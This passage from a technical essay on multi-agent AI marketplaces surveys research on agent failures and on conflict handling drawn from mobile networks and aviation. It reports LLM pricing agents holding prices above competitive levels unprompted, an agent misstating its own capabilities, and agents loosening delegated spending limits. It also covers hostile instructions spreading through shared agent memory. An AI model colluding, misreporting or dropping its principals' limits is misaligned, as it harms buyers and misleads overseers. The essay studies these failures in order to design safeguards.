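The theorem shows that some groups of safe agents are unsafe, not that most are. If the marketplace knew every capability and rule, it could check any group quickly by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing the closure. It could also list the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities in advance and check each new group against the list. Making the list can be slow, because the number of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities, but the marketplace would need to make it only once for each set of rules.

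A bigger obstacle is that whoever runs the marketplace doesn't know what the agents can do, since A2A lets each company hide its agent's tools. The model also treats a capability as either present or absent, whereas a language model may complete a step on one attempt and fail on the next. And agents in the model never lose a capability, so the model doesn't cover revoked permissions.

The counterexample also involves different abilities that combine. But agents can do harm together when they all use the same ability at the same time, and the order in which they act can change the result.

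### The same agents in a different order

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, used 5,760 invented loan applications to test the effect of the order in which agents act. Four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed each application. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. Only the order changed, while the models, instructions and applications stayed the same.

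| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With this many applications, chance would move an approval rate by only a point or two. Rates were lowest when the risk manager went first. The effect probably comes from the first agent, although changing the order also changes which agent goes last and makes the decision. The larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of the earlier agents' errors, so the last agent mostly repeated what the first had said.

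Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents work separately and gave their opinions to a fifth, which acted as judge. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

The paper argues that safety depends on how agents are arranged and not on the size of their models. Its figures support the claim about arrangement but not the claim about size. The gap between the best and worst order shrank from 59 points to about 21 with the larger models, and only the small model approved nearly everyone. The models tested are also older, and all four agents in a group ran on the same model.

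Still, a bank can choose an order and test it. In a marketplace, the order depends on which seller's agent replies first, and may differ for every purchase. Lee and colleagues review other research, which found that groups of agents can develop strong shared biases even when the individual agents have none, so tests of single agents would miss these too.

### Errors that nobody checks

The loan agents were all on one team, but Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that act for different principals. Each agent had its own private documents and passwords and could communicate with the others only by message. The agents ran on 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work with a common goal to negotiations between buyers and sellers.

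No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about documents, systems and access on trust. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying. In another case, a legal agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, but the report was held by an agent it had never contacted.

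Instructions also changed as agents passed them on. Price ceilings and approval requirements sometimes became looser or disappeared when one agent delegated part of a task to another. A signed token would stop the second agent from spending above its limit, but not from working on a distorted version of the task.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol or platform does the checking. They chose their scenarios to expose failures, so the study can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary trade. But the 2,500 runs included no independent checks, which suggests that a marketplace shouldn't count on agents to catch each other's mistakes.

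Hostile instructions can spread in a similar way. If one agent is tricked into forwarding a message that contains them, the next agent receives it from a partner it normally deals with. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that how fast they spread depends on which agents are connected, how messages travel between them and what memory they share. Shared memory is especially risky because a planted note can take effect long after its author has gone, which makes the damage harder to undo.

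Testing one agent reveals little about whether a hostile message will spread through a group. Suppose each misled agent in a marketplace forwards the message to 10 others, and each of those resists it 95% of the time. One misled agent then misleads 0.5 others on average, so the message stops spreading. If the marketplace grows and each misled agent forwards the message to 40 others who are just as resistant, the average rises to 2, and the number of newly misled agents doubles at each step until few are left to mislead.

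### Using up a shared resource

Agents can also fail together without any errors or attacks if each takes a little too much of a shared resource. The best-known test of this is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

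The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 instead, the catch is 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The second month's catch of 60 tons leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. In the first month each agent took only 2 tons more than its fair share, so someone checking any one catch would have seen little wrong with it.

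Piatti and colleagues ran this and two similar scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, with 15 models. Each model had 15 attempts to keep the resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o, the best, succeeded in 8 (53.3%), and most models never succeeded. Agents that could talk with each other overused the resource 21% less. But when a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents already managing the resource, the success rate fell to 33.3%.

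Those models are old, and a 2026 model could probably do the lake arithmetic without trouble, but that may not be enough to make agents cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. In a 2026 variant of GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents could write rules for the fishery as short programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted against those rules. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, as did starting with a reserve of resources.

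Like the lake, a seller's stock, a carrier's delivery slots and a marketplace's server capacity are limited resources that agents share. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the general problem as one in which each agent *i* requests the amount *x*ᵢ that is best for itself, and the total Σ*x*ᵢ exceeds the capacity *C*, even though some other division would fit within *C* and still get the group's work done. Someone has to add up the requests to notice the problem, and no single agent sees them all.

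### Many agents reacting at once

Sometimes there is enough for everyone, but the agents all try to get the same thing at the same moment. Financial markets had this kind of trouble long before language models. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the fall largely to a fund's program for selling stock-index futures, contracts tied to the future value of a share index. The program set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume of trading and made the fund's program sell even faster. Economists have since disputed how much the fund's program mattered, but the feedback did not require any program to malfunction.

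Correlated behaviour can cause trouble even without such feedback. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each need a server, and two sellers can each handle 60 orders a day. If each agent picks a seller by its own coin toss, the first seller gets 50 orders on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and gets more than 60 on only about 2% of days. If all the agents instead follow the same signal, such as a price comparison site that favours each seller on half of all days, one seller gets 100 orders and turns away 40 buyers while the other gets none.

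In both cases, any one agent picks the first seller half the time, so a test of that agent gives the same result. The difference lies in the correlation *ρ* between the agents' choices. For *N* agents that each choose the first seller with probability *p*, the variance of its orders is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 agents, even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 5 to about 16.5, so the seller would often have too many orders. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news are likely to be correlated.

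*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026) found this effect in an experiment with language-model agents. The agents received correct evidence about which service had spare capacity, so they crowded onto that service and left other capacity unused. This happened because agents with the same input had the same probabilities of choosing each option. A group completed more jobs when its members received different numbers in their instructions than when they all received the same number, although the overall share of agents choosing each option was nearly the same. A marketplace could apply this finding by giving each agent a different time to check for stock.

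*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that using a more diverse mix of models made overload worse when resources were scarce. Whether more sophisticated agents did better than simple ones depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. The agents knew neither the capacity nor how many agents there were. A marketplace could estimate both, so it is better placed than any agent to judge when crowding is likely.

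### Prices above the competitive level

Sellers' agents can also harm buyers by avoiding competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival, and the agents could not message each other.

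In this simulated market, the competitive price is 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. If one company owned both firms, it would charge 1.92. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79. The firms' combined profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition.

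In the original tests with GPT-4, small differences in the instructions affected prices. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated that profit was the main goal than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause. The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, some of which warned against starting a price war. When the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings, the agent set higher prices. Concern about price wars was therefore at least part of the reason for the high prices. A seller could not have learned this by asking GPT-4, which answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

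Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the software around the model can matter as much as the model. They tested agents in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which should push prices down almost to cost. Consumers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when the agents saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round. The share was 95% when the agents saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds.

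Hiding rivals' prices from the agents can reduce overpricing, but it doesn't always work. In a separate market where the two products differed, it roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. In one run, however, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price faced an agent that could see both prices and often set its own high. The first agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and both agents' prices stayed well above the competitive level. Marketplaces would also find it hard to hide prices from rivals, since buyers need to see them and a rival can pose as a buyer.

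A pricing agent's behaviour also depends on its opponent. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent matched the program's price from the third round on. The two then split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the highest allowed price by round 21. Against some faster-learning programs, agents of the same kind ended up with prices near the competitive level. The results for mixed pairs mostly come from single runs, so they show that a pricing agent can look harmless against one opponent and keep prices high with another, but not how often this happens.

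These are simulated markets with a few sellers and stable demand. The German petrol stations described earlier provide evidence from a real market, though with simpler algorithms. In our marketplace, the two sellers' agents can see each other's listed prices, which is all the agents in the first experiment needed. The sellers' agents could keep server prices high while sending only valid messages and staying within every limit their owners set.

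### Promises that depend on the surroundings

Engineers who build complex machines from many suppliers' parts use assume-guarantee contracts for this kind of problem. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, which applies only where the assumption holds. A group of components fits together if their guarantees make all of their assumptions true.

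Comparing the two agents' contracts would let an engineer catch the fraud in the first example before any money moved. The purchasing agent's guarantee, never to make a large payment to an unvetted company, depends on every company on the approved list having been vetted. The freight agent guarantees only that it will spend no more than $600, which doesn't keep unvetted companies off the list. Spera points out that contracts check a fixed group of agents against a requirement stated in advance. In a marketplace, agents come and go, and somebody has to think of the requirement before it can be checked.

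Contracts could also save the lake if each agent guarantees to take at most 10 tons this month, provided that nobody has taken more in any earlier month. In the first month there is no earlier month, so all five agents must comply. The lake refills to 100 tons, the assumption holds for the second month, and the same reasoning applies to every month after that. The argument works however the agents decide what to catch, as long as they keep the guarantee. It fails if each agent instead assumes that the other four will take at most 10 tons in the same month. All five could then take 20 tons and empty the lake without breaking a contract, because every agent's assumption would be false.

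That last condition is the problem for a language-model agent, because nobody can prove that the agent will keep its guarantee in all the surroundings that the assumption allows. A test can support a weaker promise, such as failure on fewer than one order in 1,000. Such promises combine to some extent. Among 100 agents with one order each, the chance that at least one fails is below 100 × 0.001, or 10%, whether or not their failures are correlated. But the chance that all 100 fail at once could be practically zero if their failures are independent, or nearly one in 1,000 if they all fail in the same situation. The individual promises don't distinguish these two cases, and a marketplace can absorb one bad order much more easily than a hundred at once.

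The assumption is just as hard to write. For a pump, it might be a range of temperatures and pressures, but a purchasing agent's surroundings include any text a seller might send. Assuming that no seller will send a misleading message would make the guarantee easier to keep, but software can't reliably check that assumption, and dishonest sellers would break it. If the assumption allows any message, tests can't cover every case. The surroundings also respond to the agent. A pricing agent that behaves competitively with one rival may not do so with another, so each agent's contract would have to describe how its rivals set their prices.

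Writing the contracts for the ordinary software around the agents is more practical. Suppose a seller has 60 servers, and the marketplace lets at most 30 agents hold reservations at a time, for up to two servers each. The seller's software guarantees that the 60 servers are in stock, and the marketplace's software guarantees the two limits. The agents then can't reserve more servers than exist, whatever their models do and however closely their choices are correlated. They could still reserve all 60 servers without buying any, so the marketplace would also need an expiry time for reservations.

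This works because the marketplace can count servers. It has no comparable number for prices, because the competitive price depends on the sellers' costs, which the marketplace doesn't know.

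## Detecting and settling conflicts between agents

Two purchasing agents may each order the last two servers at the same moment. If both are within budget and have valid authority, neither a stock count nor the limits on each agent can determine which one gets the servers. Mobile phone network operators have had this kind of problem since the 4G era, because they run several control programs that adjust the same equipment, sometimes in opposite directions. These programs increasingly come from different companies, and researchers have measured the effects of conflicts between them.

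### Programs that share a radio network

A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. Open RAN, a set of specifications from an industry body, the O-RAN Alliance, lets an operator run control programs from many suppliers on one network. Programs called xApps react within 10 milliseconds to a second, and those called rApps work on longer timescales. One program might save energy while another improves coverage. A single operator chooses all the programs, so this is an easier case than a marketplace.

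The Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. The network examples below come from *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers.

| Type | Mobile network | Marketplace equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: two programs set the same parameter differently | One program lowers the setting that decides when phones switch to a neighbouring cell, to relieve a crowded cell. Another raises it to stop phones switching too early. | Two agents order the last server. |
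| Indirect: different parameters affect the same area | One program tilts an antenna while another changes the switching setting. Both move the boundary between cells. | One agent sets a delivery date while another schedules building work at the same entrance. |
| Implicit: a hidden effect on another program's goal | An energy-saving program turns off some of a cell's capacity. Another program, which protects download speeds, sees them fall and has no information about the cause. | One agent checks stock so often that the site slows down, and another's order misses an expiring price. |

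In a direct conflict, the latest command replaces the earlier one, and the program that sent the earlier one isn't notified. That program doesn't detect the intended effect, so it sends its command again in the next cycle. The two programs can keep overwriting each other's commands indefinitely.

The boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts is less clear. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, complain that the official definitions are hard to tell apart. Their survey calls a conflict indirect if engineers already know how the parameter affects the other program's goal, and implicit if the effect shows up only as worse performance. An implicit conflict can therefore become indirect once somebody works out the cause.

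The Alliance's documents leave much of the solution open. O-RAN Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024* describes the first edition of its report on conflict mitigation, which covers only certain commands from xApps. The report sets out procedures for detecting and resolving conflicts but does not prescribe an algorithm. O-RAN Alliance's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* adds work on conflicts between the policies that guide the network over longer periods. According to the survey, no Alliance specification yet covers conflicts between programs on separate controllers, so operators must rely on management interfaces or their own agreements.

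### Profiling programs before they run together

An operator can check for conflicts before it deploys a new program. A framework called PACIFISTA runs each program alone in a test network and records how often it chooses each setting. It then compares the records of two programs and gives the pair a conflict severity score between 0 and 1. The operator can refuse to run pairs with high scores.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, point out that this score doesn't show how well the network will perform, which also depends on how often each program acts. Because each command stays in force until the next one, a program that acts more often gets its way more of the time. If program *i* acts every *τ*ᵢ seconds, its weight in the prediction is

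*w*ᵢ = (1/*τ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/*τ*ⱼ).

If one program acts every 0.1 seconds and another every 5 seconds, the faster one has a weight of 10/(10 + 0.2), or 98%, so it wins almost every time even though nobody gave it priority. If both act equally often, the network may swing back and forth between their settings, or the program that always acts just after the other may dominate.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested the method on an emulated network with an energy-saving program and one that maximised download speeds. The method forecast performance well for combinations of timings they had not used to build the profiles. It assumes that a program makes much the same decisions whatever the others do. This suits language-model agents poorly, since the pricing agents described earlier behaved differently with different rivals.

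Two programs that control the same parameter don't always conflict. The survey describes research on programs that act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range. If the programs' ranges overlap, one value can fall within both. Similarly, a buyer who needs delivery by 14 March and a warehouse that is full until 10 March can agree on any date in between.

Another option is to merge the programs into one before deployment. *xApp Distillation* (2025) trained a single program on the policies of several others. In some simulated cases, the conflict-handling schemes it was compared with caused up to six times as many network outages as the merged program. But the operator has to retrain the merged program to add another program to it. A marketplace can't merge the agents of rival sellers, because the sellers want them to compete.

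### Detecting conflicts while the programs run

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect because the controller can compare each new command with those already in force before passing it to the base station. To detect indirect conflicts, the controller also needs a list of which parameters affect each other. It can usually detect an implicit conflict only after performance drops, and then has to identify which recent change was responsible.

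Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, tested a conflict detector on a real base station with five phones. One program divided the station's capacity into three shares of about a third each and moved capacity from idle shares to busy ones. Another guaranteed one phone in each share 40% of the station's total capacity. Over 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its share (classed as direct conflicts), 49 in which the guarantees together exceeded the total (indirect), and 11 in which a share repeatedly changed (implicit).

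The experiment was designed to produce conflicts. No share could grow beyond 39%, so a 40% guarantee could never be met, and three such guarantees add up to 120%. The counts therefore don't measure how common conflicts are in ordinary networks, but the test shows that software can detect them on real equipment. It also shows that a controller can settle a conflict correctly and still not get the result it ordered, because the base station treated the shares as rough weights instead of hard caps. In one stretch of the run, usage exceeded the cap in 39% of measurements.

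Detection also gets harder as networks grow. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz report more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell. Even 20 programs that each adjust five shared parameters create about 10,000 combinations to check in every control cycle. In their simulations, a machine-learning classifier identified the type of conflict with nearly perfect accuracy, 3.2 times faster than fixed rules did.

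### Priority and rejection

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to decide in advance which program wins. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a real base station and three phones. One program favoured priority users, while the other divided capacity equally between the priority and ordinary groups.

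With one phone in each group, both programs set an even split. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first program raised that group's share to 58%, while the second kept it at 50%. Without conflict handling, the two programs repeatedly overwrote each other's settings, and download speeds fluctuated for every phone. When conflict handling was on, the controller rejected the second program's command whenever it conflicted with the first's.

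Over ten runs with conflict handling, the average standard deviation of download speeds was 0.65 megabits per second, 78% lower than the 2.96 over ten runs without it. The average speed was slightly higher with conflict handling (15.1 against 14.2), but speeds varied so much from run to run that this could be chance.

The system was stable, but the losing program did nothing to protect ordinary users, because its choices took effect only when the other program made the same ones. An operator can accept this because it decides how much each group of users matters, but a marketplace that always served one buyer first would soon lose the others.

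### Changing or delaying a command

A controller can also grant part of what a program requests, or wait to see whether a conflict does any harm. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example in which a coverage program sends a command to raise a base station's power by 1 decibel and an energy-saving program sends one to lower it by the same amount. The operator wants the weakest signal to stay above −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal). The controller predicts the effect of the two commands and allows for an error of 3.36 decibels, based on its past prediction errors.

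| Weakest signal now | Decision | Commands the controller sends |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | Tolerate, because even a bad error would leave the signal strong enough | Both |
| −95 dBm | Wait, because the outcome is uncertain | Only the increase |
| −102 dBm | Intervene, because the signal is clearly too weak | Only the increase |
| −92.5 dBm, after the longest permitted wait | Intervene as little as possible | The increase and 14% of the cut |

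In the last row, the controller calculates the largest cut that still keeps the signal above the limit after a bad error: −92.5 + 1 − 3.36 + 95 = 0.14 decibels. The energy-saving program gets about a seventh of the cut it requested, whereas strict priority for coverage would give it nothing. In simulations with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this method reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%.

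Another approach is scheduling, where the controller chooses which programs run at a given time. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, simulated one program that set transmission power and another that assigned frequency blocks to users. Without coordination, the first program might give power to a block nobody was using. Performance fell by 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving ones.

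A scheduler that could switch each program on or off did better than this, but worse than running either program alone. When it switched a program off, that program's last settings stayed in effect. The best results came when the scheduler could also choose simple programs that divided power or frequencies equally, probably because each original program was trained with the other resource divided equally and the scheduler could now restore that condition. A suspended marketplace agent will likewise keep affecting other buyers through any stock it has reserved, so the marketplace should release that stock.

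### When the simulated copy is wrong

Some controllers test possible compromises on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the network, before applying one. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the copy is wrong. In its seven-cell simulation, an energy-saving program requested about 0.01 watts of power for the central cell, and a coverage program requested about 40 watts. The controller could choose either request or one of 19 levels in between.

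They scored each choice by the total data rate minus a penalty for power use. "Regret" was the gap between the score of the controller's choice and the best possible score. With an accurate copy and a low penalty for power, a controller that always followed the copy had no regret. They then set the transmission power of neighbouring cells in the copy to ten times its real value. The controller's average regret rose to 11.19, and the total data rate was about 53 megabits per second when about 64 was achievable.

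To address this, they compared the copy's predictions with what happened on the live network. When the average error became too large, the controller stopped using the copy and returned to the best setting it had already tried on the live network. This reduced the regret to 0.55. However, the method requires a copy that is accurate at first and a network that changes slowly enough for old settings to remain useful. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the error threshold using the same runs they used to evaluate it, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

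The simulation also shows that a compromise can be worse than granting either request in full. At some power levels between the two requested, interference made the total data rate lower than at either requested level. Similarly, if two buyers in a marketplace each need a pair of servers that work together, giving each buyer one server satisfies neither.

### Aircraft that follow the same rules

Open RAN's documents leave the decision method to whoever builds the controller. The technical standard for aviation's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) goes further and mandates the method, so every manufacturer implements the same logic.

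A TCAS unit queries nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each could come dangerously close, mainly by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft that are five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. If the time is too short and their altitudes are too close, the unit tells the pilot to climb or descend, whichever it calculates will separate the aircraft better. It also sends the other aircraft's unit a message that restricts its choice, for example by forbidding it to pass above if the first aircraft is going to.

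If both units select a climb at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to descend, but the rule works because both units apply it in the same way, so neither has to predict what the other will do.

TCAS can still fail if someone departs from the rules. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and 71 people died in the collision. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

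A standard can't fix a purchasing agent's decisions in this way. Even if every buyer had to use the same language model, the agents would have different instructions, and even identical instructions don't guarantee identical answers. Sharing a model would also make the agents more likely to crowd onto the same seller. Conflicts between aircraft are also easier to settle because the choice is between a few vertical manoeuvres and both crews want to avoid a collision, whereas two buyers who want the last server have opposing interests.

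But the marketplace can set its own rules for settling conflicts and run them in ordinary software. For example, it could give the server to whichever order arrived first and break exact ties in favour of the lower order number. The agents may bargain however they like before the software applies these rules.

### Locks and quotas in the marketplace

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something. If the purchasing agent reserves two servers while it arranges delivery, the reservation needs an expiry time, say 15 minutes, in case the agent crashes or never comes back. An agent that returns late may still act as if it held the servers, so the marketplace should give each reservation a new number and refuse orders that cite the number of an expired reservation.

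Locks can also leave agents stuck waiting for each other. One agent might hold the servers and wait for the last delivery slot, while another holds the slot and waits for the servers. This can't happen if every agent has to reserve servers before delivery slots. As with transponder addresses, the choice of order hardly matters as long as every agent follows it.

When conflicts are rare, the marketplace can do without locks. It gives each listing a version number, which changes whenever the price or stock does, and each order includes the version number the agent read. If the listing has changed since, the marketplace refuses the order and the agent has to read the listing again. This method catches direct conflicts, but it would miss an order that clashes with building work at the buyer's entrance, because no shared record connects the two.

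Quotas divide something scarce. Suppose three buyers request 10, 20 and 50 servers from a seller with 60. Dividing the stock in proportion to the requests gives them 7.5, 15 and 37.5 before rounding. But this rewards exaggeration, because the first buyer could get 13.3 by asking for 20. A better rule offers each buyer an equal share, 20 servers, and gives any they don't need to the others. The buyers then get 10, 20 and 30, and the third can't get more by asking for 100.

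A quota has to apply to each principal rather than each agent, or a buyer could triple its share by running three agents. The marketplace can enforce this with the identity credentials described earlier.

### Priority rules and circuit breakers

Serving the first order first is easy to understand, but it gives faster software an advantage. A marketplace can reduce this advantage by collecting orders for a minute and then dividing the stock among all of them. It can also raise the priority of buyers who have lost several times in a row, so that no buyer loses every time, as the program did when the controller always rejected its conflicting commands.

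A system that settles a conflict should also tell the losing agent that it lost. In Open RAN, a program is not notified when its setting is replaced and keeps trying to apply it. A message such as "sold to another buyer, more stock on Thursday" gives a language-model agent a reason to stop, although it might still look for a way around the refusal.

A circuit breaker suspends activity when a measurement goes outside its normal range. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two booksellers on Amazon that used simple programs to price a book about flies. Each day, one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Together these rules raised the prices by about 27% a day, until the book was listed for more than $23 million. A circuit breaker that suspended any listing whose price doubled within a week would have stopped this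 after three days, without the marketplace needing to know how either program worked or what the right price was.

The threshold is hard to set, because a breaker that trips too easily blocks honest trade. Agents may also react to the breaker itself. China introduced one for its stock markets in January 2016, and it ended trading early on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it, saying that investors had rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold. A breaker does nothing about prices that are too high but steady, as they were in the experiments with pricing agents.

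### Cancellations and disputes

A cancellation period, like the cooling-off period described earlier, shifts some risk to the seller, and agents could exploit this systematically. If cancelling is free, a purchasing agent can order from both sellers, wait for a better price and cancel one of the orders. If 100 agents do this, the sellers receive 200 orders and lose half of them. A small fee, or a limit on how often each buyer can cancel, makes this less attractive. The marketplace should also complete steps it can reverse in seconds, such as taking a payment or making a reservation, before steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending a truck.

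Some conflicts need a person to settle them. If the servers arrive on 16 March, the two companies may disagree about whether the "deadline" of 14 March was for arrival or dispatch. The marketplace can hold the payment until the buyer confirms delivery, give the buyer a week to complain and ask both companies for their agents' signed records. A person then decides what the deadline meant and divides the held money accordingly. The marketplace can add that definition to its terms so software can apply it next time. Courts may still have to decide who bears any further loss.

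People can review only a limited number of disputes. If a marketplace has 100,000 orders a day and one in 1,000 leads to a dispute, it has to settle 100 disputes daily. That number could grow quickly because agents can write complaints with almost no effort. A deposit that complainants lose if their complaint is baseless would discourage such complaints. The marketplace may also have an interest in the outcome, for instance if one seller brings in much of its revenue. Large disputes should therefore go to an outside arbitrator.

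### Where the comparison with radio networks fails

A network operator can say how much data a watt of power is worth, because it pays for the power and sells the data. Its controller can use this value to choose between two programs. When two buyers compete for the same stock, nobody has the authority to set such a value. The marketplace can choose a rule for dividing the stock, but it can't calculate whose project matters more, and each buyer has a reason to exaggerate the importance of its own.

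Radio programs also act through a known list of parameters. There are two thousand per cell, but engineers can name each one, and every command passes through a controller that can read it. A general agent's possible actions are open-ended. The purchasing agent might email the seller's staff, post a review, ask another agent to place the order, or buy on a second marketplace. If a seller lists its last server on two sites, both can sell it without breaking their own rules, and only the seller's own stock system can prevent this. The Open RAN specifications have a similar gap, since they don't yet settle conflicts between separate controllers.

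Language models may help with requests that no fixed list covers. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent reads operators' requests, such as keeping delays below 400 milliseconds, and chooses which control programs to run. If the network then misses a target, a second agent looks for the cause and advises the first on its next attempt. In tests with 17 programs and 19 requests, the system met its targets in 28.6% more cases than earlier methods. With one of the smaller models, adding the second agent increased the number of successful cases by half.

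A marketplace could use a similar pair of agents to suggest why two orders clashed. But in Li and colleagues' system, ordinary software judged success by comparing measurements with numerical targets. The marketplace has such numbers for stock and delivery dates, but not for whether a seller's agent misled a buyer. It would often learn of that kind of conflict only through complaints, so it needs to check them carefully for patterns.

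## Testing and certifying compliance

The marketplace would have fewer complaints to check if it could turn unreliable agents away before they traded. It could ask each company for a certificate, but certificates cover different things. Some show that an agent's messages follow the protocol. Others show that the company running the agent manages its AI systems in an orderly way. Only a few cover what the agent does, and those need by far the most evidence. A company could legitimately hold the first two kinds even if its agent regularly buys the wrong servers.

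### Testing the messages

Software can test an agent's messages by sending it requests and comparing its replies with the specification. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes the official test suite for version 0.3 of A2A. The suite separates mandatory requirements from optional ones and selects tests based on the capabilities declared in the agent's card. An agent whose card doesn't list push notifications doesn't have to pass the tests for them.

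The official kit mainly serves programmers who write A2A software libraries. UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance* is a quicker check for companies that run agents. It grades any live address within seconds, and a company can repeat it whenever its software changes. UltraSkye reports that A2A's maintainers found compliance among real-world agents to be "near zero", although many sites advertise A2A support. This is a second-hand remark from someone promoting a tool, but if it is even roughly right, most of these agents would fail the easiest kind of test.

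Running such tests once is usually enough, because ordinary software assembles the messages the same way each time. But the tests don't check whether the content is true. A seller's agent that quotes $18,400 for servers the seller doesn't have will pass if the quote is in the right format.

### Auditing the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. An accredited auditor first reviews the documents and design of the organisation's management system, then examines how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks.

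*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares this standard with three other schemes, partly by how each treats hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. It requires companies to test reliability but sets no minimum result, so in principle a company could meet that requirement with an agent that fails one order in five, provided it had planned and documented its tests.

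The certificate is still of some use to the marketplace. The buyer's company corrected its spending limit, but the correction never reached the agent because of how the company had connected its systems. A management audit might catch that fault, whereas a test of the agent alone probably wouldn't.

### Certifying the agent

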